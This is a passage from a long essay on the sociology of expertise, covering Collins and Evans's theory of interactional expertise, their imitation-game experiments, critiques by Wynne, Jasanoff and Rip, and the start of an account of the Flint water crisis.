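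Collins and Evans borrow a classification from the sociologist Stephen Turner, in which some experts, such as physicists, have authority across society, while others, such as theologians, have it only among their followers. They add that a farmer's knowledge of sheep is continuous with a radiation ecologist's, so the two can be combined, whereas nothing in a horoscope connects with either. They also think that most members of Western societies can already tell that astrologers and scientists belong to different social circles. They call these suggestions "groping" and accept that opinions about which fields are respectable change over time.

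The suggestion about continuity is the most useful of these because people can check whether it applies. The farmer's claim about penned sheep, for example, would change what the scientist expects to measure. The appeal to what most people already think works only where nobody seriously disagrees. Governments rarely consider consulting astrologers about fallout, but they do face disputes over whether, say, a traditional remedy belongs in a discussion of medicine, and the theory as it stands gives them little help with those.

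Scientists themselves sometimes choose experts from surprising fields. When the French researcher Jacques Benveniste reported that water kept biological effects after dilution had removed the active substance, scientists brought in stage magicians to examine his work. Collins and Evans argue that if the scientists only wanted a quick and public way to reject an unwelcome claim, they were neglecting their duty to test it. But magicians are specialists in deception, so it makes sense to add them to the core-set when scientists suspect fraud. Magicians hold no scientific certificates, so bringing them in shows that scientists will accept experience-based experts when it suits them.

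### Four kinds of science

How much the specialists can contribute also depends on the state of their science. In what Collins and Evans call normal science there is no major dispute, and scientists can act as consultants much as an engineer does on a bridge. (A hostile lawyer can still reopen even routine procedures in court.)

Collins and Evans call a science Golem science, after the clumsy giant of Jewish legend, when its core-set has not yet agreed but can be expected to eventually. In 2002 their examples were whether some genetically modified potatoes damaged the stomach linings of rats and how strongly mad cow disease was linked to the human brain disease CJD. They thought that only people working in the relevant laboratories and medical schools should influence the answers. But they gave the public a larger share than in normal science in deciding what to do in the meantime, because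 the specialists did not yet know the answers and might not be studying the question that worried the public. That share would shrink, perhaps over decades, as the specialists came to agree.

Historical sciences deal with a single course of events that nobody can rerun in a laboratory, such as long-term weather or the effects of modified crops on a whole landscape. Because these systems are complicated and sometimes chaotic, Collins and Evans expected no agreement in the foreseeable future. They therefore thought governments would need permanent institutions to bring specialists and the public together.

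Collins and Evans call a historical science reflexive if the outcome also depends on what people do. Their example is global warming, because the amount of warming depends on political choices about emissions. Here they would also bring specialists in politics, policy and regulation into the technical phase. The public would still have its ordinary political say, and any solution would need many people to change how they live.

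Collins and Evans were too pessimistic about how much a historical science can settle. Climate scientists now agree that human activity is warming the planet, although future warming still depends partly on what people emit. A science can contain both settled and unsettled questions, so the four labels work better for particular questions than for whole sciences.

A large part of the public also has relevant experience of some technologies, such as cars, bicycles and personal computers. If drivers find a car impossible to use, it is a bad car whatever its engineers think. Collins and Evans therefore count users as contributing to the technical side of design, but they warn against treating every other science the same way.

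### Two crashes in 1984

Collins and Evans were uneasy that second-wave studies always seemed to recommend more public participation. They offer two demonstrations, which Collins had studied earlier, as cases where their own theory implies that the public should participate less.

On 17 July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel by rail. People watched from a grandstand and on television, and the flask survived. "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything," said the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall. Other experts were not convinced, because the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact.

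On 1 December 1984, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration deliberately crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in California with 75 dummies on board. Its tanks held anti-misting kerosene, a fuel meant to make fires less likely in crashes that passengers would otherwise survive. Fire destroyed almost the whole aircraft, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts disagreed, pointing out that the crash was more severe than the organisers had intended because a steel pylon had gone into one of the engines. They also noted that the fire was weaker than it looked, that some passengers could have escaped, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at the start.

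In both cases, viewers saw a dramatic result without the knowledge to interpret it, and they drew conclusions before the experts could explain. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation to certified experts, including some who represented environmental and safety groups. They note that a narrower group of judges would have served environmentalists better here, even though environmentalists usually want wider participation.

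The two cases are good evidence that people can misread a test they have watched, but weaker evidence about participation, because nobody in either audience had asked to judge anything. The electricity board staged its crash to persuade people, and viewers could have judged it better if somebody had told them about the missing rails. Collins and Evans also say that the public seemed to find Marshall unconvincing anyway, so ordinary discrimination may have protected them where technical knowledge could not.

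### What interactional expertise looks like

The theory depends heavily on the idea that someone can understand a specialist field without being able to work in it. Collins first published this idea in 1996, in a debate about artificial intelligence, and later recognised himself as an example. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade with gravitational-wave physicists, and found that he could talk physics with them over dinner although he could not do a calculation or help to build anything.

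In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) print part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build two very large detectors. Barish said he already knew enough about unwanted noise from a prototype with arms 40 metres long. LIGO's arms would be 4 kilometres long, so the same amount of noise would matter a hundred times less. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light inside the instrument. Barish said it had not, although LIGO would have to use it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement might produce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish replied, "Of course," but said this would be technical noise, which takes hard work to remove but is not a fundamental obstacle.

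Collins had found a real gap in the argument, with help from what a disaffected LIGO scientist had told him. But Collins could not say how large the extra noise would be, and the decision to build depended on its size. Barish built the detectors, and after an upgrade they recorded a gravitational wave in September 2015.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans began testing interactional expertise in 2004 with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions hidden players and tries to tell which one is a machine. In the Cardiff version, both players are people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to.

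In the colour-blindness experiment, the colour-blind players had grown up hearing people who see colours talk about them all the time. If language is enough, a colour-blind player should be able to pass as colour-sighted, and a colour-sighted judge should do no better than chance at identifying them. Most people who see colours have spent little time listening to colour-blind people, so when they pretend to be colour-blind, a colour-blind judge should be able to identify them. The researchers call these arrangements the Chance and Identify conditions. Comparing them helps to separate knowledge of a group from a general talent for bluffing.

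They score each condition with an identification ratio. If $R$ judgements are right, $W$ are wrong and there are $N$ in total, including the don't-knows, the ratio is

$\frac{R - W}{N}$

A ratio of 0 is what guessing would produce on average, and 1 means that every judge was right. Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give these results:

| Experiment | Chance condition | Identify condition |
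|---|---|---|
| Colour-blindness | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blindness | 0.13 | 0.86 |

In all three experiments, judges did much better in the Identify condition than in the Chance condition, as expected if people learn a group's language by living among its members. The colour-blindness result is the weakest. Its ratio of 0.33 would mean about two right answers for each wrong one if every judge had given a definite answer, so a fair number of colour-sighted players fooled colour-blind judges too. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, concluded that people cannot be told apart from a group's full members in conversation if they are well immersed in its language, but can be if they are not.

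Under Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis, somebody who has learned only the language of a field can in principle match a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. The blindness experiment was supposed to find the limit of this. Collins and Evans did not really believe the hypothesis, and were surprised when blind players passed so well as sighted. In one exchange, the judge asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball in tennis. Four other judges later read the answers, and two thought one player was blind while two thought the other was.

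However, the numbers were small. The counts on the slides correspond to 14 judgements in the Identify condition and 56 in the Chance condition. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out that some participants in the blindness experiment played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The judges also made up their own questions, so some players faced harder ones than others.

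Arsal's team ran a different version, in which eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people with little contact with blind people. Arsal and colleagues found evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with its members. This support from another team using another method is stronger evidence than the very small p-values on the Cardiff slides.

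### Collins among the physicists

In the best-known test, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins himself and to another physicist in the field. The organisers sent both sets of answers, without names, to nine more gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that one set was Collins's. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports that seven said they could not tell which, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result on 6 July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges" (Cardiff University, *The Imitation Game*, 2016).

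The questions needed some thought. One was whether the mirrors of a detector keep moving after a burst of gravitational waves has passed. They don't, though an older kind of detector, a heavy metal bar, keeps ringing. Another was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if the mirrors carried opposite electric charges.

Although there were only nine judges, the result is good evidence that fewer than 30 per cent of gravitational-wave physicists could have picked Collins out from these answers. If 30 per cent could, the chance that none of the nine would do so is only about 4 per cent ($0.7^9$). The result is much weaker evidence of how he would have done with other questions or against another physicist.

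The organisers had also made the test easier for him in some ways. They banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised the players' doctorates. They edited the answers to remove signs of style, and told the judges to concentrate on substance. The ban matters because physicists use mathematics when they talk. Collins and Evans argued that many physicists get by without it, but an experimenter in the field told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to his work.

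In 2015 Collins tried again, with eight new questions and more kinds of player. Markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The players included three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Collins reports these average scores:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
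|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as one another, and rated scientists in the neighbouring field of astronomy only slightly above the social scientists. This supports the theory's claim that most scientists should be grouped with the public on questions outside their specialism, although the evidence comes from only eight people besides Collins. The social scientists who did not know his work gave everyone similar marks. Collins concludes that the public is easy to fool because all experts look alike to it.

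He also found that his knowledge had gone out of date. On one question, he was sure that the physicists were wrong about why someone might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. Physicists had accepted that view ten years earlier but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter much more.

### What passing proves

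Passing the imitation game shows that somebody can talk about a field as its members do, on the topics the questions cover. Collins and Evans say that people need not pass to have interactional expertise, because few could manage a decade of fieldwork. They suggest that people use the game as a thought experiment, asking which questions they would fail and whether those failures matter for what they want to say. They also concede that the strong interactional hypothesis needs modifying, since some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

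Passing the test does not show that somebody judges well. Collins and Evans claim that an understanding learned through language can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, and they point to peer reviewers, who assess work they could not have done themselves. The reviewer in Physics World disagreed, and would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who had passed the test. The 2015 scores do not settle this, because they measure what people already knew. A referee can read the paper, check the data and do the calculations, and an outside physicist would be much better at that than Collins, though Collins would know better which problems the specialists currently worry about. When he once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in a heated disagreement with the physicists,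 and he and Evans later called the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

Who counts as an interactional expert is also less clear than it was in 2002. Collins now says that interactional expertise is everywhere. Even gravitational-wave physicists know most of their own field through talk, because each works on a narrow part of it. This makes the idea more plausible but less useful for deciding whom to admit to a technical debate. Collins and Evans share this worry, and object to people who use the phrase to claim a place in such a debate without showing where their expertise came from.

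### Machines that talk like specialists

The idea of interactional expertise came partly from an argument about whether computers could be intelligent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that they could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that someone can learn to talk about chairs without sitting in one, provided she lives among people who do. But Collins and Evans recall that he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because they cannot be socialised.

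Language models now discuss specialist subjects fluently after learning largely from text, and they can do the mathematics that the organisers banned from the test in 2006. If a model passed that test, anyone who treats Collins's success as evidence of understanding would have to treat the model's the same way, unless socialisation gives a person something the test doesn't measure.

Collins gives an example of what that might be. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper claiming that his old gravitational-wave signals matched bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber's reputation had fallen so low that physicists disregarded it. In 2015 it still passed the program that screens submissions to the physicists' main preprint server.

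A model that learned only from journals could make the same mistake about Weber's paper, much as Mbeki did about AZT. But some of what physicists say to each other gets written down, in this case by Collins, and a model can learn from that. It would be harder for a model to judge whom to take seriously this month, before anybody has written about it. By 2015 Collins himself could no longer answer many questions of that kind. He kept 104 emails from the first Monday and Tuesday after LIGO's signal appeared. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them.

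## The charge that the theory restores technocracy

Collins and Evans expected readers to find their 2002 paper interesting and move on. Collins recalls in his foreword to *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies*, edited by Caudill, Conley and others (2019), that colleagues instead attacked them for bringing back technocracy and the bad old days of the 1950s. Reviewers rejected their papers and grant applications, some conferences turned them away, and at one point the group had to decide whether to give up the work. The opposition made Collins and Evans work much harder to explain and develop their ideas, which Collins later thought may have been a good thing.

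Collins and Evans had never proposed that experts should rule, and their theory leaves the political phase to everyone with a stake. Their critics feared that experts would decide public questions indirectly, either by defining the questions or by treating choices about values as technical ones. Wynne, Jasanoff and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, made this case in the June 2003 issue of *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that had published the original paper. Collins and Evans replied in the same issue.

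### Who chooses the question?

Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, set out to subvert what his subtitle calls "the hegemony of propositionalism". A propositional question asks whether some statement is true, such as whether a crop's pollen harms butterflies. Wynne thinks Collins and Evans treat public disputes as if they consisted mainly of such questions. His argument, which he restated in 2008, runs roughly like this:

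1. A public dispute about a technology usually involves several concerns at once, and people disagree about which of them matter.
2. Which knowledge is relevant depends on which concern one has in mind.
3. Official bodies usually pick the concern beforehand, most often risk, and present their choice as part of the science.
4. So anyone who starts by sorting people according to whether they have relevant knowledge has already accepted the official choice.

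An official can dismiss a claim because it is false or because it is irrelevant. Wynne complains that officials confuse these two reasons, and that Collins and Evans do the same. Suppose a woman at a hearing on a nuclear plant describes how its managers concealed an earlier accident. She may be right, but a chairman who thinks the hearing is about radiation doses will dismiss her account as irrelevant. When the two reasons are confused, people who raise a different subject appear to have got the science wrong.

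This is why he objects so strongly to the phrase "risk issue". It sounds like a description, so officials who use it never have to defend their decision to leave everything else out. Wynne (2002), in *Risk and environment as legitimatory discourses of technology*, argued that talk about risk can help to justify a technology, although people usually think of it as criticism. A company can hope to show that its product is safe, but it may find it much harder to show that anybody needs it.

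Wynne agrees that scientists know more than other people about technical questions in their own field, and finds it slightly absurd to have to say so. When he wrote that every democratic citizen is a legitimate participant, he meant a participant in deciding what the issue is. The philosopher Martin Kusch took him to mean that every citizen was qualified to help estimate the chance of a nuclear accident, which Wynne calls a misrepresentation. Wynne does not use the term "lay expertise" for what citizens contribute in deciding what the issue is, because deciding what matters is not a specialist skill.

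Wynne's best example of a political commitment that passed for science comes from his own career. In the early 1980s he worked at an East-West research institute in Austria, which had published an influential two-volume study of the world's energy supply. Its computer models seemed to show that the world needed a new nuclear power station every two days for fifty years, or about 9,000 of them. Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), in *Strife of Brian*, that his colleague Bill Keepin had found that the models' hundreds of parameters and thousands of variables made no difference to the results. Keepin could get the same figures from the starting assumptions with a pocket calculator, and nobody had validated those assumptions.

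But Collins and Evans could use this story too. Keepin found the fault because he had worked in the energy group and knew how the models were built. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had supported the study, sent the criticism to specialists for review and backed it when he could find nothing wrong with it. Wynne himself describes the work as partly "straightforward science". Members of the public might well have objected that the study ignored what they cared about, but they could hardly have discovered that the models did nothing.

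### The reply on framing

Collins and Evans answered in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). According to Wynne, they assigned framing to political institutions and regarded the ability to take part in it as the ordinary "sociality" that everyone has. This fits their original paper, which had admitted that specialists might not be studying what worried the public. That paper had also said that the technical and political phases should run in parallel, with the political phase having priority at first when scientists are unlikely to agree in time.

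Wynne also attributes to Collins and Evans the view that nuclear power is "only" a question of whether it is safe, because parliament has already decided everything else. That view is hard to reconcile with what the 2002 paper says about unsettled science. Nothing in the theory prevents a government from asking people what they want to know before it looks for experts who can help find out. The fourth step of Wynne's argument therefore doesn't follow, since a government can sort people by relevant knowledge without accepting the official question, as long as it has argued about the question first.

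Wynne's further point, which is harder to answer, is that many public concerns are about science itself, so framing is not simply a political matter to hand over to somebody else. People worry that researchers exaggerate what they can predict and control, or that commercial promises decide what gets studied. Parliament cannot deal with these worries in advance, because they often arise while the scientists are working. For example, nobody in Cumbria could have complained before June 1986 that the ministry's scientists would be so sure about the three weeks.

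### Durant on Wynne's two kinds of people

Wynne believes that powerful institutions are especially bad at noticing their own assumptions. He proposed an "inverse law" that people become less reflexive as their power rises, where being reflexive, in this literature, means habitually questioning one's own assumptions.

Darrin Durant, who later wrote a book on populism with Collins, Evans and Weinel, criticised Wynne's account in *Accounting for expertise* (2008). Wynne reports the criticism in his reply. Durant thought Wynne had broken down the supposed gulf in knowledge between experts and the public but replaced it with a gulf between two kinds of people. He objected that in Wynne's studies members of the public question themselves relentlessly while experts never do. He also complained that Wynne had buried the inverse law in a footnote. He noticed that Wynne sometimes describes the public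 as thoughtful individuals and at other times as people who follow whatever norms surround them.

Wynne agreed that his picture of the public contained a tension, but denied thinking that experts and the public were different by nature. He attributed the difference to people's situations. One hill farmer he interviewed had a brother who worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. The farmer's friends from further away blamed the plant for the contamination, but his neighbours depended on it for their living. He could not remove this conflict, so he thought about it and talked about it very clearly. A powerful institution in a similar position can often deny the conflict and leave other people to deal with it.

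Wynne added that scientists doing research question one another a great deal, because science has many specialisms, people move between them, and everybody competes. His complaint is about science in the hands of institutions that use it as public authority. (He also accepts that no institution could function if its members went back to first principles all the time.)

This is a good answer to the charge that Wynne thinks scientists are incapable of self-criticism, but it does much less to support the inverse law. By his own description, officials in all his cases were using science to assert an authority that the public contested, so he was likely to find them on the defensive. The American AIDS activists are a counterexample, because many came to call their early opposition to placebos naive once activists were helping to run the trials. Power may have made them more self-critical because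 they now shared responsibility for the results. The British parents who blamed the MMR vaccine had far less power than the health department, but their campaigners were not quick to doubt themselves as the evidence against their claim grew.

### Jasanoff on the technical phase

In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff objected to the two phases because she denied that anyone can separate the technical part of a decision from the political part before the politics is done. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) gives the reasoning more fully. Governments usually ask scientific advisers for a balanced opinion based on incomplete evidence from several disciplines, on matters that nobody's training quite covers, and seldom for settled facts from the advisers' own discipline. Such an opinion combines a view of what is likely with a view of what would be prudent. If so, advisers are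 already making political choices during the technical phase, and calling that phase technical hides those choices from the people entitled to argue about them.

Jasanoff also shows that politicians fight over where to draw the line between technical and political questions. During the American presidential campaign of 2004, prominent scientists accused George W. Bush's administration of betraying science, partly because it gave so little support to embryonic stem cell research. Bush answered that science was important, "but so is ethics". Jasanoff reads this as an attempt to turn the dispute into one that politicians get to settle. It may not be her best case against Collins and Evans, who could say that research funding is a political matter. But it shows that somebody has to decide which questions are technical, and that the people who decide may have a lot to gain.

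Her other objection is that countries certify experts differently. In *Judgment Under Siege* she says three "bodies" must earn the public's trust: the body of knowledge, the experts, and the committees through which they give advice. Americans argue mostly about the knowledge, and talk as though "good science" would settle matters if everyone kept money and politics out of it. British governments have relied more on individuals with a record of sound judgement and public service, and German ones on committees that represent a suitable range of institutions.

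In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue that deciding which facts matter for politics is also a value judgement, and that each nation's ways of establishing public facts reflect its history. After studying mask-wearing in 16 countries, Jasanoff told Social Science Bites (2022) that only in America had it become a test of whether someone was for or against science. By her classification, a theory that defines experts by long experience looks rather British. People elsewhere might be hard to persuade of it, though this doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

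### The reply on separation

Collins and Evans think that many of their colleagues make too much of blurred boundaries, since two things can differ even when nobody can say exactly where one ends and the other begins. They concede that expertise and politics may be impossible to keep apart in practice, at least in local planning, but say that the two are still easy to separate analytically.

Regulators have often used a test called LD50, which finds the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals exposed to it. A court that bans a chemical because of this test accepts both that deaths in rats are some evidence of the danger to people and that the evidence is strong enough to justify a ban. These are separate questions, even when one committee answers both. Toxicologists can help with the first. The second depends partly on how bad a needless ban is compared with a poisoning, and toxicologists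 have no special authority on that.

Collins and Evans also defend the distinction between science and politics with the example of the tobacco industry, which spent years misrepresenting studies of smoking and disease to sell cigarettes. If science were entirely political, they say, nobody could complain that the industry had distorted the evidence. The industry would simply have had its own point of view, and its opponents could fight it politically but not scientifically.

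Jasanoff's partial answer is to make experts more accountable. She had earlier praised American courts because cross-examination can bring out the values behind expert testimony so that lay people can judge them. Such accountability would help against a tobacco company. But a company could disclose all its funding, submit to cross-examination and still be wrong about lung cancer, and someone would need to know enough epidemiology to say so.

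Collins, Evans and Jasanoff agree that politics gets into expert advice, and disagree mostly about how to respond. Collins and Evans want scientists to try to keep it out, as judges try to keep their sympathies out of a verdict. Jasanoff thinks this talk of purity makes the remaining politics harder to see, and prefers institutions that expose it. A government could do both, as the best courts more or less do.

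### Rip on where specialists come from

Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, objected that core-sets are the wrong place to start. Before a dozen specialists can argue, somebody must have paid for laboratories, trained students and protected the field while it had produced little. Rip wanted sociologists to study how these protected spaces form and how early choices limit later ones.

Suppose that manufacturers have paid for thirty years of research on how well a pesticide kills insects, and that hardly anyone has paid for research on what it does to soil. Someone applying the theory would correctly identify the insect specialists as experts, but wouldn't learn from it that the people who could have warned about the soil were never hired to study it.

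Collins and Evans had quoted Rip in their 2002 paper as saying that participation is not a citizen's right in itself but "has to be earned on the basis of specific claims". They had also explained that they began with sciences like gravitational-wave physics because they knew them well and because these were the traditional hard case, and that other starting points were possible. So they can accept Rip's objection without much trouble. A government without soil ecologists can pay to train some, but it first has to notice that soil matters, and someone from outside the core-set may have to point this out.

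### The Owls

Collins and Evans later proposed some institutions of their own. Their book *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017) defends a position they call elective modernism. It asks people to choose to value science for the values scientists are supposed to live by, such as honesty, disinterestedness and a willingness to look for errors in their own claims. The argument doesn't rely on science being true or useful. It also gives them a better answer about astrologers than they had in 2002, since they can now prefer experts who gained their experience while trying to live by these values.

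Collins and Evans, in *Populism and science*, compare independent experts to independent judges and a free press, because all three make it harder for a government to do as it likes. But experts may only advise. A government may overrule even a strong scientific consensus as long as it openly says it is doing so, but it may not ignore, distort or deny the scientists' advice. Under this rule, Mbeki could have refused to supply AZT but could not have claimed that the scientific literature was on his side.

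Somebody then has to establish what the consensus is. In the 2017 book, Collins and Evans propose a committee of natural and social scientists, whom they call the Owls, to report what the relevant specialists agree on and how firmly, without recommending a policy. The Owls would need to be able to tell an active dispute from one that the specialists have abandoned, but they would not have to settle the science themselves.

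The government's freedom to reject the experts' advice largely answers the charge of technocracy in its ordinary sense of rule by experts. But the Owls can report only how far scientists agree on a question that somebody has asked. If a minister asks whether a new crop is safe to eat, the Owls may truthfully report that nearly all toxicologists think so, and people who object to the crop for other reasons will hear that science is against them. Jasanoff could also ask who would appoint the committee, and whether one that satisfied the British would satisfy people in other countries.

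The case for elective modernism has a weakness too. Collins and Evans write that decisions will be better if people who work by scientific values have more weight, but insist that this is not because such people are more likely to be right. A mother deciding about a vaccine surely wants to know whether the doctors are right. The doctors' honesty and habit of testing claims matter to her largely because they help the doctors catch mistakes.

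By this stage Collins and Evans had accepted one of Wynne's main points, that the deficit model wrongly assumed scientists had framed the problem correctly and that it dismissed the public's other concerns. But they think the public has a different deficit. In their view, people expect science to be infallible, when it is a craft that sometimes fails like any other, and they lose faith when it does. Wynne has long complained that institutions give up the deficit model only to reinvent it. He could fairly call this another example, though Collins and Evans may still be right about what the public expects.

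Collins and Evans are less fair to their critics when they say in a footnote that colleagues who want to democratise science have something in common with populists. They define populism as treating the view of one part of the people as the will of the whole. Wynne's complaint is that institutions impose a single meaning on a public that holds many views, so by that definition he is closer to populism's opponents.

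### A genetically modified beet

Suppose a company applies to sell a sugar beet with an added gene that lets it survive a powerful weedkiller. Farmers could then spray the whole field and kill every plant except the beets.

Collins and Evans would first separate the questions. Whether the beet is safe to eat is a laboratory question on which toxicologists should eventually agree. The beet's effect on weeds, insects and birds across the countryside is a historical question, on which they would not expect agreement for a long time. They would invite ecologists to work on this second question, along with farmers who have sprayed beet and know which weeds come back. Shoppers, neighbours and shareholders would have their say in the political phase. The Owls would report how far the specialists agreed, and ministers would decide.

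Before any of this, Wynne would want a discussion about what the beet is for, who would profit from it, and what anyone could do if the scientists turned out to be wrong. He has described how regulators of genetically modified crops handled such concerns. They treated moral objections, such as the feeling that scientists were playing God, as private matters that shoppers could settle by reading the label. When people worried that institutions were exaggerating their control over the consequences, regulators referred the worry back to scientists for more risk assessment. They hardly asked whether the crops did any good, because they assumed that any product a company wanted to sell must benefit somebody.

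Jasanoff would ask why different countries reach different answers. In a case at the World Trade Organization, the United States accused the European Union of keeping out genetically modified crops illegally and unscientifically. American critics saw Europe's precautionary principle as a political excuse for avoiding proper risk assessment. Jasanoff thinks the principle can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. She could say that the Americans had also made a political choice, which was to let a product be sold until someone shows that it does harm.

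| Stage | Collins and Evans | Wynne and Jasanoff |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Citizens and politicians, in the political phase | Any citizen, in public, with officials giving reasons for whatever they leave out |
| Studying the beet | Toxicologists, ecologists and experienced farmers | The same people, with outsiders free to challenge what they measure and why |
| Advising ministers | The Owls, on how far specialists agree | Advisory bodies whose members and judgements are open to public review |
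| Deciding | Ministers, who must admit it if they overrule a consensus | Ministers, who must also answer for how they framed the issue |

The two columns differ most in the second row, and a real trial shows why. The British government's farm-scale evaluations, which reported in October 2003, compared modified crops with conventional ones. Fields of modified beet had fewer weeds, bees and butterflies than fields of ordinary beet. Fields of modified maize had more weeds than fields of ordinary maize, partly because many farmers sprayed ordinary maize with atrazine, a strong weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. The modified maize therefore looked good for wildlife in comparison with a way of farming that was about to end.

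If the question is whether a new crop would make things worse, it seems natural to compare it with what farmers do now. Someone who wanted farming to change might prefer to compare it with organic fields. Ecologists can say what either comparison would show, but they can't use ecology to decide which one to make. Collins and Evans could rightly say that this choice belongs in the political phase, but a government that had made it before the trial would have had to reconsider it once atrazine was being phased out, while the ecologists were still working. Running the two phases in parallel would help only if people outside the trial could interrupt it.

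### Which objections the theory can absorb

Collins and Evans can accept that citizens should help choose the questions, that countries may need different kinds of committee, and that past funding affects which specialists exist. They had already conceded part of this in 2002. They could also let outsiders challenge a study while it is under way, but they would then have to explain how to tell a useful challenge from an attempt to obstruct the work.

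Collins and Evans cannot accept Jasanoff's claim that politics determines which part of a decision is technical. If she is right, their theory cannot tell a government whom to consult, because the government will have already made that choice by deciding what counts as technical. The example of LD50, the dose that kills half the animals tested, counts against the strongest form of her claim. How well tests on rats predict effects on people doesn't depend on politics, even though politics may decide whether a court considers those tests.

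Wynne's disagreement goes deeper in one way, because he thinks Collins and Evans are working on the wrong problem. He calls the effort to classify kinds of expertise a side issue that distracts from institutions that refuse to recognise what people are concerned about, so no improvement to the classification would satisfy him. But he also says that when different groups bring different knowledge to a public issue, people should validate it as far as possible. Somebody therefore has to check the farmer's claim about weeds and the ecologist's claim about skylarks, and Wynne gives no general way of choosing who.

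## Flint's water and the argument over who should speak for residents

In 2015, residents of Flint, Michigan, who distrusted their tap water found an engineering professor in another state to check it. Together they showed that it contained dangerous amounts of lead while state officials were still calling it safe. Some residents later turned against the professor. Scholars now argue over whether the case shows that residents like these should take part in science themselves, or that scientists can learn enough to speak for them.

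### Brown water and official reassurance

On 25 April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. The city had about 100,000 people, most of them Black. It was short of money and planned to use the river only until a new pipeline was ready. Its voters had little say, because the governor had given the powers of the mayor and council to an emergency manager. When the council voted 7 to 1 in March 2015 to go back to Detroit's water, the manager refused.

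Many older houses in Flint got their water through lead pipes. Detroit added orthophosphate to its water, which forms a mineral coating inside a pipe and keeps most of the lead out of the water. The river water that replaced it was more corrosive, and Flint added no orthophosphate because the state's Department of Environmental Quality had not required any. The old coating began to break down and lead entered the water from the pipes, so tests of the river or at the treatment plant could not have found it.

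Residents could not see or taste the lead in their water. They noticed that the water smelled and was brown, mostly from iron, and later they noticed rashes and hair loss. In the summer of 2014, the city found bacteria in the water and told people to boil it. In October, General Motors stopped using it at an engine plant because it corroded metal parts. In January 2015, the city admitted that the water contained too much of a chlorine by-product. Officials treated these as separate problems and kept saying the water was safe.

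LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four whose children had rashes, got the city to test her water for lead in February 2015. The test found 104 parts per billion, and the federal government required action at 15. A second test found 397. Officials blamed her plumbing, but it was plastic. Walters also read the city's water reports, noticed that they mentioned no treatment to prevent corrosion, and told Miguel Del Toral, a drinking-water specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The state had assured his agency that Flint was using such treatment, and only admitted in April that it wasn't. Walters had found the most important fact in the case by reading documents, much as the American AIDS activists had read trial protocols.

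She also sent samples to Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech, who had spent years investigating lead in Washington, DC's water. One contained 13,200 ppb of lead, more than twice the federal threshold for hazardous waste. Del Toral described the danger in a June memo. After a journalist published it, a state spokesman said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax".

### Three hundred kits

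In August 2015, Edwards's team sent 300 sampling kits to Flint. Residents' groups distributed them around the city and collected the bottles. Each household left its water unused for at least six hours and then filled three bottles: one immediately, one after the tap had run for 45 seconds and one after two minutes. The first bottle mostly shows what the tap and indoor plumbing add, while the second is more likely to contain water that has stood in the pipe from the street.

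By early September the team had results from 252 homes. In 101 of them, the first bottle contained more than 5 ppb of lead. The 90th percentile, the level that a tenth of the homes exceeded, was 25 ppb.

The city's own 90th percentile for lead in the first half of the year was 11 ppb, below the limit of 15. It had collected 71 samples, but state officials told it to discard two high ones, including one from Walters's house. With 71 samples, the 90th percentile is roughly the eighth-highest reading. Discarding two from the top moves it down to what had been the tenth-highest, which was enough to bring Flint under the limit. The city had also told people to run their taps the night before sampling, which washes out some of the lead.

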